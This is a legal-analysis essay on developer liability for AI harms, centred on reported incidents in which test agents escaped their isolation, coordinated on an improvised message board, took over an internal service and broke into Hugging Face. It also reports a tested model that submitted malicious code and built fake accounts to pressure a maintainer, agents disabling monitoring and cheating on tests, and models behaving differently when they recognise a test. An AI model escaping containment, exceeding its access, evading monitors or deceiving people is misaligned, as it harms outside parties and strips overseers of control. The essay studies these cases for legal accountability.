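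Some families are trying to use criminal law in their civil suits. In four of the San Francisco cases, the negligence claim relies on California's crime of aiding suicide, and one of the four also relies on manslaughter, according to Reason's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. The suicide statute applies only to someone who "deliberately" aids, advises or encourages a suicide, so OpenAI can object that nobody at the company acted deliberately. Involuntary manslaughter is the better choice because it requires only criminal negligence, the standard under which PG&E pleaded guilty.

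## The Hugging Face intrusion and harm without a death

In the lawsuits over ChatGPT, OpenAI can point to the user's choices. It has no such defence for the events of July 2026, when AI agents it was testing broke into another company's computers without anyone asking them to. No one was hurt. California sued OpenAI in November, but a prosecutor would struggle to find a criminal offence that fits.

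### How the agents got out

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own. In early July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of large numbers of agents. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and the agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol.

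Instead they found a way onto the internet and looked for anything that might help them pass. They guessed that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, might hold solutions. Between 11 and 13 July they took control of parts of its systems and copied some private code and data.

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices studying what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra of METR, an institute that tests frontier models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported on this work in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, they found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face.

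OpenAI says it did not know about the attack while it was happening. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced a break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data was safe. It did not connect the break-in with its agents until 20 July. If this account is right, nobody at OpenAI knowingly let the attack continue. Any case for recklessness therefore depends on what OpenAI's staff had seen in the two months before.

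### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's report describes several earlier episodes.

| Date | What the agents did | Who noticed at the time, by OpenAI's account |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent could not finish its task without the internet. It tried to get around the block and failed. | OpenAI mentions nobody. |
| 12–13 May | Agents began leaving notes for each other on an internal software service. One used a stranger's exposed login to search Hugging Face. | OpenAI mentions nobody. |
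| 26 May | By this date, agents had reached the internet through the same service. | At about this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in the hacking test took administrator control of the service. | An alert led responders to the test and the message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. |
| 4–5 July | Heavy use by the agents made the service crash. | Responders discovered the takeover and shut the service down. |

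The last three rows are strong evidence of foresight, because OpenAI admits that its staff knew of these events before the attack. They knew that agents were escaping their restrictions and, by 5 July, that some had taken over one of the company's systems. They had not yet seen agents do serious harm to an outsider. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) concluded from the report that the company had missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these warnings could have prompted an earlier response.

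A developer that repairs the faults it finds is harder to call reckless, so the company's best defense is its response on 5 and 6 July. It revoked the login that the agents had shared, blocked the weaknesses it had found and told the software's maker about the flaw. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents got out the next day through a different, previously unknown flaw. The repairs had fixed particular weaknesses, but the agents had already shown that they would look for others. A court would want to know who approved the restart two days after the company discovered a takeover, and what that person had heard about the events of May and June.

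Other facts in the report came to light too late to prove foresight. After the attack, OpenAI searched millions of records of earlier runs and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had increased during training. This is evidence of foreseeability, because a reasonable company might have searched sooner. The creators of the hacking test had also suggested that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. If the staff had read the creators' warning before July, they could have connected it with the agent of 8 May, which had tried to break out because its task was impossible.

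The independent investigation cannot settle what the company knew. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked the researchers to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI for information about May and June.

### California's complaint

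California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two civil statutes, the state's Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which lets public officials act against a public nuisance. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

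The two statutes treat the company's state of mind differently. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state does not have to prove intent or recklessness. Wilfulness matters only when the judge sets the penalty, which is at most $2,500 per violation. Knowledge matters more in a nuisance claim. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeal court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes because they had known of the hazard. OpenAI could also object that a public nuisance must affect a considerable number of people, and that its agents mainly harmed one company. That may be why the state stresses what such agents could do to power grids and hospitals, in a passage quoted in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026).

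California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI can hardly deny that it had removed safeguards or that it knew the models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it. The dispute is over whether it knew that the isolation was inadequate. The state alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" the signs, which would suggest recklessness if it ignored them and negligence if it missed them. The state can leave both possibilities open in a civil case, but a prosecutor alleging recklessness could not.

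"Entirely" is probably too strong. One of the three outside investigators, an expert on such models, published a personal essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* on the blog Planned Obsolescence, so the attack was not obvious to everyone. But she had not received OpenAI's alerts in May, June and July, and a court would ask what a reasonable developer that had received them would have expected.

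The state may find deception easier to prove. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict control and constant oversight during such tests. OpenAI says agents used an unapproved message board for weeks and that the company took a week to discover the attack. California would still have to produce the assurances and show that they were likely to mislead people, but it would not have to prove that anyone foresaw an attack on Hugging Face.

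### Which of the 80 incidents show foresight

Bonta described the attack as "only one of 80 known incidents". The number came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026). California says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these, according to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026).

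Press coverage of the suit gives no dates for the 80 incidents, so the total proves little about foresight. An incident in August is not evidence of what OpenAI knew in July, and neither is one in May that the company discovered only when it searched its records after the attack. By OpenAI's account, its staff noticed trouble at least three times before the attack, in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. A court could rely on these three warnings more safely than on the total of 80, because they have dates and all involved the software service through which the agents later escaped.

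Some of the company's other disclosures have the same problem with dates. In September it published six reports of worrying behaviour alongside OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. The reports cover the previous six months, which include time before and after the attack.

The later incidents still help California's case, because a judge deciding whether to order changes has to consider future risk. According to Boone, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If OpenAI's agents cause more serious harm, all 80 incidents will count as earlier warnings.

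### A problem at every major laboratory

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out for a challenge that "every major AI lab" had identified. He added that OpenAI had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

Common practice is relevant to whether OpenAI's conduct was a gross deviation from the proper standard, but it does not excuse negligence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugs liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios either, but Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a precaution.

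Pusateri's reply may help the state, since a company that has identified a challenge knows about it. OpenAI's August report describes cheating by models on tests as a problem the company has studied for years. But cheating usually means something much milder, such as finding an answer on a public website, and a developer can know that its models cheat without expecting them to attack a company. The challenges the laboratories had identified by November are also poor evidence of what they knew in early July.

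After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed, Slabe reports. It had failed to seal the test environments "due to a misunderstanding". Meta made a similar disclosure in August. These cases support OpenAI's claim that the problem is widespread, but they came to light too late to have warned OpenAI. They also suggest that other developers had not been watching their tests closely, which is a weak defence to a negligence claim.

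### Who held the knowledge

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know in early July that the message board existed, or understand why the agents' communication mattered. An internal team had seen the board in May, and responders had traced it in June. As at P&O, the people who had received the warnings apparently lacked the power to change the system.

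Under the broad American rule of respondeat superior, its leaders' ignorance would not protect OpenAI if one of its employees had committed the whole offence. An on-call engineer who advised against stopping a test could be reckless if he understood the danger to outsiders. Under the Model Penal Code's narrower rule, prosecutors would need to prove that a high managerial agent authorised or recklessly tolerated an offence, so the leaders' ignorance would be a good defence if true. It would help much less in a civil negligence case, because the state or a victim could ask why the responders' findings had not reached the leaders.

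In a British test that same month, two organisations each had part of the knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and ran it with its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm had resulted. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

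The institute knew how it had set up the test, and Anthropic presumably knew more about how the model tended to behave. Under the rules of attribution, a prosecutor can't add Anthropic's knowledge to the institute's. To prove recklessness, the prosecutor would need evidence that one of them understood both the setup and the danger, such as a warning Anthropic had sent the institute. A civil court could more easily find both negligent and divide the damages between them.

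When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce how often it attacked. Both organisations would find it hard to claim ignorance if the same thing happened again. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also described the scenario as a test more often, so these results may not predict their behaviour outside a test.

### Crimes that do not require a death

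Manslaughter and corporate manslaughter both require a death. Prosecutors cannot avoid this by charging an attempt, because attempted homicide generally requires an intention to kill.

Reckless endangerment still requires danger to someone's life or body. California has no general offence of this kind, but New York, where Hugging Face is based, does. A prosecutor there would have to prove that OpenAI consciously disregarded a substantial risk of serious physical injury. Copying code and data from a platform for AI developers does not obviously create such a risk. The state's fears about hospitals and power grids would matter only if the July tests had endangered such systems, but the agents were looking for material that would help them pass the tests. The charge would be much more realistic if agents had entered a hospital's network after OpenAI had seen them disrupt similar systems.

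Computer-crime statutes cover harm to data and machines, but most of them require more than recklessness about the break-in.

| Offence | What the defendant must intend or know | Where recklessness is enough |
|---|---|---|
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | Nowhere |
| Same Act, reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation | The damage |
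| California Penal Code, section 502, unauthorised access | Knowingly accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access | Nowhere |
| UK Computer Misuse Act 1990, unauthorised access | Intent to gain access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Nowhere |
| Same Act, section 3ZA, serious damage or a significant risk of it | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised | The serious damage |

A burglar who breaks into a network and carelessly destroys files could be guilty under the second row. OpenAI's staff meant the agents to hack targets inside the test, but there is no public evidence that anyone meant them to enter Hugging Face. The agents' own aims do not count as the company's mens rea. Slabe is therefore largely right that no existing offence squarely fits, though that does not settle whether legislatures should create one.

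California's section 502 comes closest, because it also covers a person who knowingly causes someone else's computer to be accessed. If OpenAI's staff had learned in May that agents were using strangers' logins on Hugging Face and had let them continue, a prosecutor could argue that the staff knowingly caused unauthorised access. But OpenAI says its team saw the message board and some forbidden internet access, and does not mention the logins. To meet the law's knowledge requirement, a prosecutor would need documents or testimony showing that the staff knew about the logins.

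A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, brought a civil claim against OpenAI under this statute in September, according to The San Francisco Focal's *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026). The statute gives the right to sue to the owner or lessee of the affected computers or data, so an outside group may not be entitled to sue. Hugging Face chose not to sue and worked with OpenAI to repair the damage.

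In England, the public nuisance offence that might apply to the warehouse developer would fit a hack better than endangerment does, because the serious harm it covers includes damage to property and serious inconvenience. Recklessness is enough for the offence, but prosecutors would still have to show that the tests had put the public or a section of it at risk. OpenAI could then try to prove that it had a reasonable excuse, arguing that measuring a model's hacking skills before release protects the public. That is a good reason to run the test and switch off safeguards that block hacking, but a weaker reason for not watching the agents closely, because developers can monitor a model without stopping it from showing what it can do.

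### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view

Civil liability depends less on what anyone knew. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on harm caused by AI under the private law of England and Wales. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the taskforce considered a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The statement does not bind any court or cover criminal law.

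Whether the intrusion was foreseeable depends largely on how a judge describes the kind of act. A judge could call it breaking out of a test to find help with a task, which OpenAI had seen its agents do in May, or hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company, which had not happened before on that scale. English courts do not usually require a defendant to have been able to foresee every detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole in Edinburgh, and a boy was burned when a lamp fell in and exploded. The House of Lords held that burns were foreseeable even though the explosion was not. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not escape liability just because its agents had used a software flaw that nobody knew about.

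The Taskforce was more cautious about holding developers liable when other people misuse their general-purpose models. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, it thought a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger", but only in rare cases. This view would help OpenAI if the victim of a criminal who had used ChatGPT sued the company. It is much less relevant to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running the agents itself and nobody had misused them. In the Claude test, the institute was the deployer and Anthropic the developer, so a court would have to examine what each could have foreseen.

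A hacked company might still recover little for negligence in England. Courts there rarely award compensation for purely financial loss unless the defendant had taken on some responsibility towards the victim, and it is uncertain how far they would treat copied data as damaged property. If the same agents had shut down a hospital's equipment and injured a patient, the limits on recovering financial loss would not block the patient's claim for the injury.

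## Bills that make recklessness the test for AI developers

Existing offences did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion because nobody died and, as far as anyone knows, nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to break in. In 2022 Canada's government had proposed making it an offence to recklessly release an AI system that then causes serious harm. The offence required neither a death nor intent. Two later American bills instead proposed protecting developers from lawsuits unless they had been reckless. None of the three bills has become law.

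### Canada's offence of releasing a dangerous system

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of Bill C-27, which was mostly about privacy. Section 39 would have made it an offence to make an AI system available without lawful excuse, "knowing that or being reckless as to whether" its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to an individual, or substantial damage to an individual's property. The use of the system also had to cause such harm or damage. A company could have been fined up to C$25 million or 5 percent of its global revenue, whichever was greater. The maximum for a company with revenue of C$20 billion would have been C$1 billion, compared with the fine of at most $3.5 million that PG&E received for 84 deaths. An individual could have gone to prison for almost five years.

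The Supreme Court of Canada had already defined recklessness in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985), holding that a reckless person knows his conduct could bring about the prohibited result and goes ahead anyway. Prosecutors would therefore have had to prove that the accused knew of the risk. Under the rules for organisations that CIPPIC describes, they would probably have had to prove that a senior officer knew, so the warehouse testers' note would not have been enough unless somebody senior had read it.

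The harm also had to be likely. Section 39 referred to the use of the system, which most naturally means its use by all customers. The warehouse model disabled the interlock only three times in a thousand, so a single run was unlikely to hurt anyone, but a manager who knew that the model would run thousands of conveyors could hardly have thought an injury unlikely.

After a death, prosecutors would often have had a stronger case under criminal negligence, which was already an offence in Canada. It requires "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives or safety, but courts judge it by how far the defendant departed from what a reasonable person would have done. CIPPIC cites two companies that pleaded guilty to causing deaths through criminal negligence. Metron Construction was a builder whose overloaded platform collapsed, and Detour Gold was a mining company where a worker died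 after exposure to leaking sodium cyanide. Section 39 would mainly have added coverage of property damage, an explicit reference to psychological harm, and fines that grew with a company's revenue.

Section 39 covered only making an AI system available, although the law firm Blakes summarised the offence as also covering a company that used one. The section would not have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI was running the agents in an internal test and the victim was a company rather than an individual.

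In 2023 the government proposed amendments, set out in Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), that would have made awareness easier to prove. An operator with reasonable grounds to suspect that a high-impact system had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards were not working, would have had to investigate. If the suspicion was right, the operator would have had to stop the system and report to a new regulator. Operators would also have needed written procedures for staff to pass on such problems. These rules would have created dated records of what a compliant company knew, and made it hard for a company that ignored them to explain why its managers knew nothing.

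The House of Commons approved the bill in principle on 24 April 2023, according to openparliament.ca's *Digital Charter Implementation Act, 2022* (2022), and sent it to a committee. The bill never reached a final vote. The parliamentary session ended in January 2025, and all unfinished bills died with it (Fasken, 2025).

### Two American shields

Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, in the US Congress on 12 June 2025. According to its opening findings, uncertainty about liability has slowed the use of AI in medicine, law and finance. State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in Illinois on 4 February 2026.

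| | RISE Act | Illinois SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Anyone who creates, modifies or controls an AI product, or sells one under its own name | A developer that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing |
| Harm covered | Any harm from an AI error when a licensed professional uses the product to serve a client | Death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through acts of the model that would be crimes if a human committed them |
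| What the developer must publish | A model card (similar to a system card), the instructions that shape the model's behaviour, and clear guidance for professionals on known faults | A safety protocol and, at release, a report summarising test results and the steps taken to address risks |
| When the protection fails | Recklessness or wilful misconduct, or harm caused by a late update to the documents | The developer caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or did not meet the publication duties |
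| Definition of recklessness | None | None |
| Stage reached | Referred to the Senate commerce committee | Returned to the state senate's Assignments Committee |

Neither shield would cover the warehouse death. A warehouse manager is not a licensed professional serving a client, and one death is far below Illinois's threshold. The worker's family could sue the developer for ordinary negligence.

The RISE Act would give developers immunity only if they publish required documents that describe the model's known failure modes. Suppose a hospital doctor uses a model to check drug doses, and the developer knows that the model occasionally reports a check it never ran. A patient dies of an overdose. If the developer had published the documents and described this fault in them, the family would have to prove recklessness or wilful misconduct. If it had left the fault out, it would have no immunity.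 The developer would have to add any fault discovered after release to the documents within 30 days.

Under the Act, a false or misleading output counts as an error only if a reasonable developer could have foreseen that it would cause harm. The immunity therefore protects developers from negligence claims, since a careless developer would otherwise be liable for foreseeable harm. The family could still sue the doctor, but a doctor who reasonably relied on the model would not be liable either. If the developer was careless but not reckless, the family might then receive no compensation.

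Under SB 3444, a developer whose model killed 99 people would have faced ordinary negligence claims, while one whose model killed 100 could have used the shield. One possible reason is that claims on that scale could bankrupt a company. Congress had the same worry about nuclear power when it passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. But as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*, that act combined its cap on liability with arrangements for paying victims. SB 3444 had no such arrangements.

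The bill's text also gave a developer's lawyers two arguments. The developer had to follow its safety protocol "prior to the release" of the model, so breaking a promise to monitor the model afterwards would not by itself have removed the shield. Recklessness removed the shield only if the developer had recklessly caused "the critical harms". A developer that knew its model might kill someone could therefore argue that it had never foreseen a hundred deaths, much as Marjorie Knoller's lawyers could distinguish a risk of injury from a danger to life.

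Another clause let a developer comply by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to test its models. Read literally, the clause meant that a developer who did either met every condition of the shield, including the absence of recklessness. A court would more likely have applied the clause only to the publication duties.

Neither bill has advanced far. Congress had not voted on the RISE Act by its intended start date of 1 December 2025, and the bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027. In Illinois, the state senate extended SB 3444's committee deadline several times before sending the bill back on 22 May 2026, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026).

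### What a victim would have to prove

In an ordinary negligence claim, the victim has to prove a duty of care, a breach of it, causation and an injury (Bryan Choi, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, 2024). Breach depends on what a reasonable developer would have done, so the victim can win without documents showing what the actual developer knew.

Once a shield applied, the victim would also have to show that the developer had ignored a serious risk without good reason. How much harder that would be depends on how recklessness is defined, and neither bill defines it. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court said that civil recklessness usually covers acting despite an unjustifiably high risk that is either known or so obvious that the defendant should have known of it. If federal courts applied this definition to the RISE Act, the patient's family might win without proving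 that the developer actually knew of the risk.

Illinois judges could have chosen between two definitions of recklessness. The state's criminal code, like the Model Penal Code, requires awareness of the risk. In civil cases, however, Illinois courts have long treated some failures to discover a danger as reckless if ordinary care would have revealed it. A developer that never ran an important test would probably keep its protection from liability under the criminal definition but could lose it under the civil one. Judges tend to read criminal statutes narrowly, which favours the defendant, but they often read limits on ordinary lawsuits narrowly too, which would favour the victim, so they could give the word a different meaning in each kind of case.

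Both texts also leave open who must prove whether the developer was reckless. Defendants usually have to prove that an immunity applies, so a court could require the developer to show that it had not been reckless. But if the victim had to prove recklessness, she would need to include facts suggesting it in her complaint, before she had any right to see the company's test records. Families in the ChatGPT cases could draw on press reports and OpenAI's own publications, but victims of a less scrutinised company would have much less public information to use.

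### The Illinois statute on audits and incident reports

Illinois passed a different bill, SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier models. From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and pay an outside auditor to check their compliance every year. The rest of the statute takes effect on 1 January 2027.

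The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Penalties apply to failures such as not publishing a document, making a false statement or departing from the company's own framework, so the state does not have to prove recklessness. Victims cannot sue under the statute, but nothing in Morrison Foerster's account suggests that the statute shields developers from ordinary negligence claims.

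The statute could still help a court decide a recklessness case, because the incident reports it requires would be dated evidence that a developer knew of a problem. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it has happened. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

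But these definitions leave gaps. Slabe cites an analysis by two other lawyers, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena, who concluded that the new state AI laws arguably did not require anyone to report the Hugging Face intrusion.

### Florida's proposal and its missing mental state

On 8 September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. The penalties would apply to any such company with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. A convicted company could have to pay a fine and compensate victims, accept a court-appointed monitor, or suspend its business in the state.

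The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) reported that Uthmeier's office did not release a full text or specify what a company would have to know or intend. That omission matters more than the list of penalties. A statute that required intent would add little to Florida's accomplice law, which already requires it. If the statute required recklessness, prosecutors could convict a company that knew its chatbot kept helping people plan attacks and left it unchanged. If it required no fault at all, a company could be guilty because one determined user had defeated good safeguards.

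Uthmeier seems to consider awareness relevant. When he described his investigation of OpenAI, he asked how aware its executives had been of the chatbot's behaviour (Perry, 2026, *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes*). But that investigation is under existing law, and Florida's legislature will not consider a bill before its regular session in March 2027 unless somebody calls a special session.

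### Making the company prove its precautions

Slabe's proposed offence would require prosecutors to prove that an AI system had caused harm above a statutory threshold, and that the defendant had developed and deployed it. Deployment would include use inside the company. Prosecutors would not have to prove recklessness. The company would be guilty unless it proved, on the balance of probabilities, that it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm.

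The proposal is modelled on a 2023 British statute under which a large organisation commits an offence if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Slabe argues that the company should carry the burden of proof because it has the evidence. In a case over the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI would have had to justify restarting its tests so soon after the agents' earlier takeover, and a prosecutor would not have needed to find out which manager had read which alert.

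Slabe accurately calls this a negligence offence with the burden of persuasion reversed. The main objection is that a company could be convicted of a crime when the evidence about its precautions was evenly balanced. Slabe replies that a laboratory which takes safety seriously would have little to fear, but that is too confident, since experts disagree about which precautions are reasonable for a frontier model. Britain's 2007 Act on corporate manslaughter also doesn't require proof of awareness, but the prosecution must prove a gross breach. A legislature could answer much of the objection by allowing conviction only if a company's precautions had fallen far below a reasonable standard.

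American precedents support the proposal only in part. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president because rats had got into food in a Baltimore warehouse, although he had not caused the problem. He was fined a total of $250. Slabe accepts that courts usually expect proof of fault when penalties and stigma are severe. He also cites TD Bank, which pleaded guilty in 2024 over inadequate controls on money laundering, but that crime requires a wilful failure.

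The harm threshold would also be hard to set, because one low enough to include the Hugging Face intrusion might include many ordinary software failures too.

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would keep existing crimes but change the rules for attributing them to companies. If a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, he would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, as though the system were an employee. Under the broad American rule of respondeat superior, OpenAI could then be guilty of computer crimes that its AI agents committed.

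Slabe objects that such a rule ignores the company's precautions. It does, but so does respondeat superior, which American courts already apply to human employees. A good compliance programme may persuade prosecutors not to charge a company, or reduce its sentence, but it is not normally a defence. A more serious objection is that most computer crimes require intent or knowledge, and a model has no guilty mind. Diamantis would let courts infer a culpable mental state from patterns of harmful conduct. However, the outside researchers who reconstructed the Hugging Face attack had OpenAI's cooperation, and a prosecutor facing an uncooperative defendant would find such patterns much harder to prove.

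Under Diamantis's rule, prosecutors could convict a careful developer whose agent did something nobody foresaw. Slabe's offence would give that developer a defence, so it is fairer for alignment failures.

### Negligence or strict liability for victims

There is a good case for requiring recklessness before a manager can be sent to prison, because a reckless manager has chosen to expose people to a danger he knew about. The case for requiring it before a developer must pay compensation is weaker, because the court has to decide whether the developer or the injured person will bear a loss that has already happened.

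Choi defends negligence because it directs attention to the people who design and test a system. A developer could not excuse itself by saying it had never heard of a common safety technique, but it would not have to adopt research that was still new. He concedes that reasonable care is hard to define when practices are changing quickly. Developers might therefore be better judged as doctors are, by whether they followed an established practice in their field, even a minority one. But if every developer releases models with known faults, that standard would protect them all, and a jury could no longer find that the entire industry had been too slow.

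Weil argues that negligence law is too narrow for frontier models. After a car crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to treat AI developers similarly, asking whether they ran the usual tests but not whether they should have released the model at all. He thinks a developer that took all the standard precautions would probably escape liability, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

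Weil's argument seems to understate what a court can do. If engineers knew a particular safeguard would fail, a jury could find that a reasonable company would have delayed the release or restricted the model's use. The argument is stronger where no one had identified a specific fault and the danger came from releasing a powerful system that nobody understood well.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes keeping negligence as the test but making it easier for victims to prove. When a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly fails to perform as safely as people are entitled to expect, he would let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already have a similar rule for defective products. The warehouse worker's family could then get a trial by showing that the model had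 switched off a safety interlock, without needing the testers' note. The developer could still try to persuade the jury that it had been careful.

Weil would go further and hold developers liable even if they had been careful. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite, that remain risky when everyone takes reasonable care. After the Hugging Face intrusion, Porcaro (2026) also argued for applying strict liability to advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, noting that juries would no longer have to decide what reasonable care means in cutting-edge research. He acknowledges that courts have traditionally used the doctrine for physical harm rather than stolen data. The activity must also be uncommon. Only a few companies train frontier models, but hundreds of millions of people use them, so whether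 advanced AI qualifies could depend on whether a judge looked at the training or the use.

Choi objects that strict liability works best when the company knows how to prevent the harm at a reasonable cost. If nobody knows how to make a model reliably safe, the threat of paying damages cannot produce that knowledge. Weil could answer that developers can always take the precaution of delaying release. Choi accepts that people who think AI is not ready for release should prefer strict liability for this reason.

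Weil would also change the purpose of punitive damages. Courts now award them mainly for recklessness or worse, but he would have courts award them when a small accident revealed a risk of a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. Suppose such a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a developer could pay at most $10 billion. If there were 1,000 small accidents for every catastrophe, a court could charge $1 billion after each and make the developer pay the full expected cost. If there were only ten, each award would have to be $100 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil recognises this limit.

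The Constitution limits punitive damages, so a court could not easily award $1 billion for an accident that cost its victim $1 million. A legislature would probably have to create a separate charge for the risk.

### Useful models and untested ones

Critics usually object that strict liability would stop companies from releasing useful models. Weil replies that if a model's benefits exceed its risks, the developer can charge customers more to cover the expected claims. He argues that liability would slow development only when the expected harm came close to the benefits, and that developers should slow down in that case.

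This reply works only if the benefits go to people who pay for the model. Suppose a model produces $10 billion of benefits a year and is expected to cause $3 billion of harm. If $8 billion of the benefits go to people who never pay for it, such as patients who receive a drug it helped discover, the developer and its customers get only $2 billion, which is too little to cover the harm. Under strict liability, the developer would withhold the model even though it would leave society $7 billion better off. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because courts can take these wider benefits into account. The drawback is that victims of a careful developer have to bear their own losses.

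A recklessness shield would encourage releases more than either rule, but that would include releases by developers who had been merely careless. Its supporters can argue that nobody yet knows what reasonable care for a frontier model involves, and that companies need a clearer standard than whatever a jury later finds reasonable. That complaint is fair in a new field, but it is a better reason to pass a statute listing specific precautions than to excuse companies that took too few.

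Recklessness also gives developers less reason to test than negligence or strict liability does. Suppose an expensive test would probably reveal a dangerous fault. If liability depends on awareness, running the test can only increase the developer's legal risk, because the developer must then repair the fault or face an accusation of recklessness. Under negligence, skipping the test would not protect the developer if a reasonable company would have run it. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm either way, so it has reason to run any test that is likely to save more than it costs. Courts sometimes treat a deliberate choice not to find out as knowledge, but a developer that never thought of the test would still be safer from liability under a recklessness rule.

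Negligence and strict liability also give developers a reason to avoid looking for risks. Test records can help victims show that a fault existed and caused their injuries, and can expose the developer to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, even though society relies heavily on them to find them. He concludes that governments or independent experts must check the testing before anyone is hurt.

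The shield bills would have dealt with part of this by making publication a condition of protection. Under SB 3444, a developer would have had to summarise its testing procedures and follow them until release, but it would have written those procedures itself and could have promised very little. The RISE Act requires a model card at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which is a somewhat higher standard if those peers test thoroughly. Illinois's new audits will have a similar weakness to SB 3444, because auditors will check whether a developer has followed a framework that it wrote itself.

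## What evidence of foresight courts would need

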